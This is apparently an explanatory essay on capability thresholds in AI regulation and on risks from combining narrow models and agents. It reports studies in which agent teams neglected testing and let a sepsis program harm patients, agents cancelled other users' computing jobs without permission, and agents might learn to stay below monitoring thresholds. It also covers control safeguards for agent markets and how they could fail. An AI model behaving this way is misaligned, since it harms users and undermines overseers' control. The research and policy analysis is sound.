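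The Act sets a higher threshold at 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold.

These rules suit harms that need many abilities better than harms that need one. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside them, however good it was. A 2023 US executive order addressed this problem by requiring developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

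Companies' frameworks usually set a separate threshold for each hazardous ability. Anthropic has one for automating AI research and another for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, and its August report describes changes to both. Such thresholds can identify a model that is dangerous in one area but unremarkable on average, but only if the framework covers that ability. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own later that year.

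### What a fixed line misses

A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations is almost the same as one trained with 10.1 × 10²⁴, but the EU presumes systemic risk only for the second. Any legal threshold has this effect, as speed limits do, and a clear number is easier to enforce than a vague standard. The bigger problem is that the relation between computing and capability changes. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, in four years a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁵ operations would need only about 6 × 10²³, far below the threshold. Models can also solve harder problems when they use more computing after training, so Aguirre proposes limits on the computing used to run models as well as to train them.

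Thresholds based on ability avoid this problem, but they can be set too high. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this claim inadequately supported, partly because AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The whole job then takes 9% + 10% = 19% of the original time. Research would be more than five times as fast, even though people still did an essential part of it.

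It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk. By then, according to rud.is, the models' abilities had risen too far for the company's best task-based tests to measure.

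An uneven profile also makes it unclear which models a capability rule covers. Anthropic's most capable model in July was an unreleased one that was better than Claude Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others. A rule for "models more capable than Mythos 5" would apply to it if regulators used the overall average, but not if they required it to be better at everything. In the table of invented systems, a threshold at an average of 5 would miss the specialist, which has the highest single ability of the three.

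Developers can account for steady growth by acting well before an ability reaches the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six, the ability can grow 2.8-fold between tests. The company would therefore have to act at about a third of the level it considers dangerous, or earlier if its safeguards took months to prepare.

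## Danger from combining narrow competences

Laws and safety tests mostly deal with one model at a time, but people often connect a model to search engines, databases, other programs and other models. A combined system is a set of components that pass work to one another and can together do something none of them could alone. In a gang of burglars, for example, the driver, the locksmith and the lookout each have an ordinary skill, and the gang is dangerous because its plan combines those skills.

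The integrator is whatever combines the separate competences into one planned course of action. It can be a person who uses several narrow tools, or a general model that calls on them. Sometimes there is no integrator, and the outcome is unplanned because it results from many systems responding to one another. The difference affects who could prevent a harm. A court can punish a person and a developer can retrain a model, but a network without an integrator has no obvious point at which to intervene.

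### How one tool can change the danger

Suppose a harm draws on planning, technical skill and persuasion, and we rate systems from 0 to 10 on each. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, so the danger is the average of the three ratings, as when a school averages a pupil's marks. Under a conjunctive rule, every ability is required, so the weakest one limits the danger. For example, a learner driver with a perfect theory score still can't get a licence without passing the road test.

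| System | Planning | Technical skill | Persuasion | Danger if compensatory (average) | Danger if conjunctive (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Persuasion tool alone | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Uneven, with the tool | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Even, with the tool | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 |

The uneven and even systems are equally dangerous under the compensatory rule. Under the conjunctive rule, the uneven system is almost harmless because it can hardly persuade anyone. Adding the tool raises the uneven system's average level by only a third, but it raises its lowest level from 1 to 7. The even system gains almost nothing from the same tool.

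Suppose the harm becomes possible at a danger of 5. Under the conjunctive rule, an evaluator who tested the uneven system and the tool separately would measure dangers of 1 and 0 and might approve both, even though together they reach 7. Under the compensatory rule, the evaluator would be warned because the uneven system alone would score 6.

Real harms rarely follow either rule exactly. A softer version of the conjunctive rule treats each level as the chance of succeeding at one of three independent steps, so that a 9 means 90%. Under this version, the tool still raises the uneven system's chance of success sevenfold, from 7% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1) to 50%, while the even system's rises only from 22% to 25%.

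Even a perfect persuasion tool would raise the conjunctive danger only from 7 to 8, because technical skill would then be the weakest ability. The table's figures hold only if the integrator joins the parts without any loss. If it could join them only at level 2, the danger would stay at 2 however good the tools were. Improving the integrator could then raise the danger sharply without any new tool.

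### A person joins the tools

AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms, shows how much more two limited components can do together than alone. One is a generator, made of language models that write programs. The other is a checker, which runs each program and scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user normally supplies the checker. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score well, has the generator vary them, and repeats the cycle.

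The generator can be wrong nearly every time and still be useful. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the system makes 50,000 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one right. The generator supplies programs for the checker to score, and without those scores the user would have no good way to find a correct program among the 50,000. AlphaEvolve can also do better than independent guessing because it builds on its best attempts.

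Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that people have since applied the system to DNA sequencing, electricity grids and quantum circuits. A user can move it to a new field by giving it a new checker, as long as a computer can score the answers.

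Choosing the problem and the checker still takes skill. Google DeepMind's researchers set up most of their mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Someone without that skill might get little from the same two components.

AlphaEvolve's uses are benign, but someone with bad intentions can also combine tools. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own. The danger then depends partly on the person's skill and intentions, which no test of the models can measure.

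### A model joins the tools

A general model can do much of the coordinating that a person would otherwise do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that none of four AI agents could produce alone. The first agent plans the work and sends the second to search for news and company filings. The third extracts the figures from the filings, the fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

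Dividing work this way can also weaken safeguards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent split a programming task into eight parts and gave each part to a different coding agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, so any difference came from how the agents were organised.

In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget would pay for treating only 14, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half the cases.

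Single agents gave more weight to catching sepsis than teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So neither a model's capability nor its behaviour as a single agent predicted how safely a team of its copies would act.

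Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they tried to fix it less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix. This statistical adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, and they explained much less of the gap in the news task.

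Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, meaning an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The study covered only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### Nobody is in charge

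When agents work for different people, there may be no manager to appoint a safety lead. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment on shared roads in which each agent's choice could seem reasonable by itself while the group used the roads badly. In one set of mixed groups, the average trip took people 44 minutes and agents 80.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) covers a wider range of situations, with 77 scenarios in which users compete for a shared resource. It compares one agent serving all the users with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The scenarios have three settings: researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers who need a shared system to approve their changes before a deadline, and a fully booked clinic that has to move routine appointments to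 make room for urgent patients. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result.

| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Approval of software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% |

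The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Other companies' models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as a meal time that fitted a medication schedule. Another agent nearly always sent the request to the agent completing the booking, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of cases because it often finished before reading its messages.

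The fixes were simple. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to prioritise the most valuable jobs. At the clinic, a few instructions were enough, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments. The single agent didn't have those instructions, so the comparison in the last row of the table favours the team. For group bookings, a software check that made the agent read its messages first rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46% for trying again.

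Groups of agents without a coordinator can cause accidents that none of their users wanted. But poor coordination should also make it harder for a group to carry out a long harmful plan. If a few sentences of instructions can raise a team's success from 71% to 95%, this protection may not last, because someone could make a badly organised group much more capable without improving any of its members.

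### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019) proposed deliberately building general intelligence out of limited parts. *Reframing Superintelligence*, which predates modern language models, describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers limited results for some task, using limited resources in limited time. A translation service might need to know a lot about history, science and engineering, but it would only translate text.

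In Drexler's model, no single service has to be general. He compares services to tiles that each cover part of the space of possible tasks. If no existing service covers a new task, a service that develops other services can create one that does. Other services match tasks to tools and coordinate the work. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, so Drexler sees little practical reason to build a single agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals.

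Drexler expects this structure to make safety easier. Developers can test each component before reusing it, and can limit its information, memory and computing power. If development is kept separate from use, a product doesn't modify itself while people rely on it. For important decisions, independent AI systems can propose competing plans and look for faults in one another's work. Models that predict human disapproval could help screen the results.

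The checks work best if the systems are independent. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, only 1% of faults will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% will when they make the same mistakes. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Services built on the same foundation model may miss the same faults, which would make the checks less reliable.

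Drexler doesn't claim that services would be inherently safe. They could help people do deliberate harm or build the kind of agent his proposal is meant to avoid, and there is no clear boundary between a safe service and a dangerous agent. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Testing components separately is least likely to reveal this last problem, which Drexler left for further study.

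### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AGI might first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that have complementary skills but are each less than generally intelligent. Such a network, unlike a product that a company designs, could become general without anyone intending it or noticing at first.

They expect this mainly because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper, specialised agents where those are good enough. Shared communication standards already help agents find and use one another's skills. People could also be part of the patchwork, for example by doing physical jobs for a network that sets its own objectives.

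The change could be gradual, as agents with new skills join, or sudden, if someone introduces a better orchestrator (a program that assigns tasks to agents and chooses their tools). The sudden change is the same jump as in the numerical example when only the integrator improves. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might form even without a central orchestrator, with agents buying skills from one another in a market.

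They propose four layers of safeguards, so that a failure in one need not be a disaster:

- **Market rules.** Agents would trade in a controlled environment with limited access to the internet and the financial system. Each would have an identity linked to a legal owner and would deposit money before taking on a high-stakes task, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic brakes would slow or stop trading when activity became abnormal.
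- **Standards for each agent.** An agent would have to resist manipulation, run inside its own restricted environment, and stop when an authorised person told it to.
- **Monitoring.** Overseers would look for sudden rises in what groups can do and for stable clusters of agents that work closely together. Some warning levels would stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to remain just below them.
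- **Law.** Governments would decide who is liable for collective harms, set rules for insurance, and prevent any group of agents from gaining too much power.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that people might find such a market easier to govern than a single AGI, because exchanges between agents are easier to observe than a model's internal workings. But the market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and any channel that lets them do so could also spread harm. People could not check millions of transactions by hand. Safer agents might cost more and lose customers to careless ones. Whoever controlled the central infrastructure could turn off the safeguards. Many of these safeguards are still proposals, so there is little evidence of how well they would work together.

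### Would one general agent do better?

One objection is that combining narrow tools is itself a general skill. Someone who directs specialists has to divide up a problem, judge work in many fields and change the plan when something fails. Drexler counts coordination as one more service, but a service that could coordinate any kind of work would be hard to distinguish from general intelligence. If so, the danger of combining narrow tools depends mostly on how general the abilities of the person or system combining them are.

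AlphaEvolve is a partial exception, because a simple rule (keep what scores well and vary it) combines the narrow tools once a person has set the problem. But the rule needs a checker that can score thousands of attempts. Nobody could build one for a plan to take over a company, since most of the plan can be tried only once. So a simple rule may be enough to make narrow tools dangerous where success is easy to check, but complicated plans in the real world probably need a person or a general model to combine the tools.

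Coordination also has drawbacks. Four agents that all talk to one another have 6 pairs to keep in agreement, and sixteen have 120. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Paliskara and colleagues, tested 260 set-ups and found that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps depend on one another.

A single general agent might therefore beat an assembly of narrow ones. Paliskara and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that one agent often does as well as a team of identical agents. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues put the time horizons of most models below three hours and argued that no single agent came close to having all human abilities. The best models' time horizons have since grown several-fold, so fewer tasks now need a team to make up for one model's limits.

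Teams still have advantages when agents can work in parallel. OpenAI used many agents for its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In another study that Paliskara and colleagues cite, simulated firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

The distinction between one general agent and many narrow ones is also blurry. AlphaEvolve uses general-purpose Gemini models as its generator, and every agent in both team studies ran on a general model. In the near future, the most common combination will probably be a general model with narrow tools. Such a model can already integrate different competences, so a tool that compensates for its weakest one could make a large difference.

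### Testing the whole system

Evaluators should test a model with the tools, memory, permissions and other agents it will have when deployed. Running the same tests with and without each of these would show how much it contributes. Evaluators should repeat the tests whenever someone adds a powerful tool or a better orchestrator, even if the model hasn't changed.

Testing every combination isn't feasible, because even 20 tools can be combined in more than a million ways. A practical method is to start from the weakest of the abilities that a particular harm requires, and look for tools, people or other models that could supply it. In the numerical example, this would lead to the persuasion tool.

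To estimate the most harm a team of agents could do, evaluators should organise it as well as a determined person could, with clear instructions and a capable lead. The clinic experiment shows how far a first attempt can understate what the same agents can do. To find likely accidents, evaluators should also test the ordinary setup that customers will use. Giving the same task to one agent and to a team would show whether the agents still behave safely when they divide the work, and whether any of them checks the final result.

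When nobody is in charge of a system, evaluators need to test whole populations of agents from different companies, mixed with people. They should report results separately for each group, because an average could hide the difference between people who lose 44 minutes and agents that lose 80. No single developer can do all of this, since each controls only its own agents. The companies that run the shared marketplaces, calendars and code repositories have records of what the agents do to one another, so regulators may need to make them partly responsible for monitoring what groups of agents can do.
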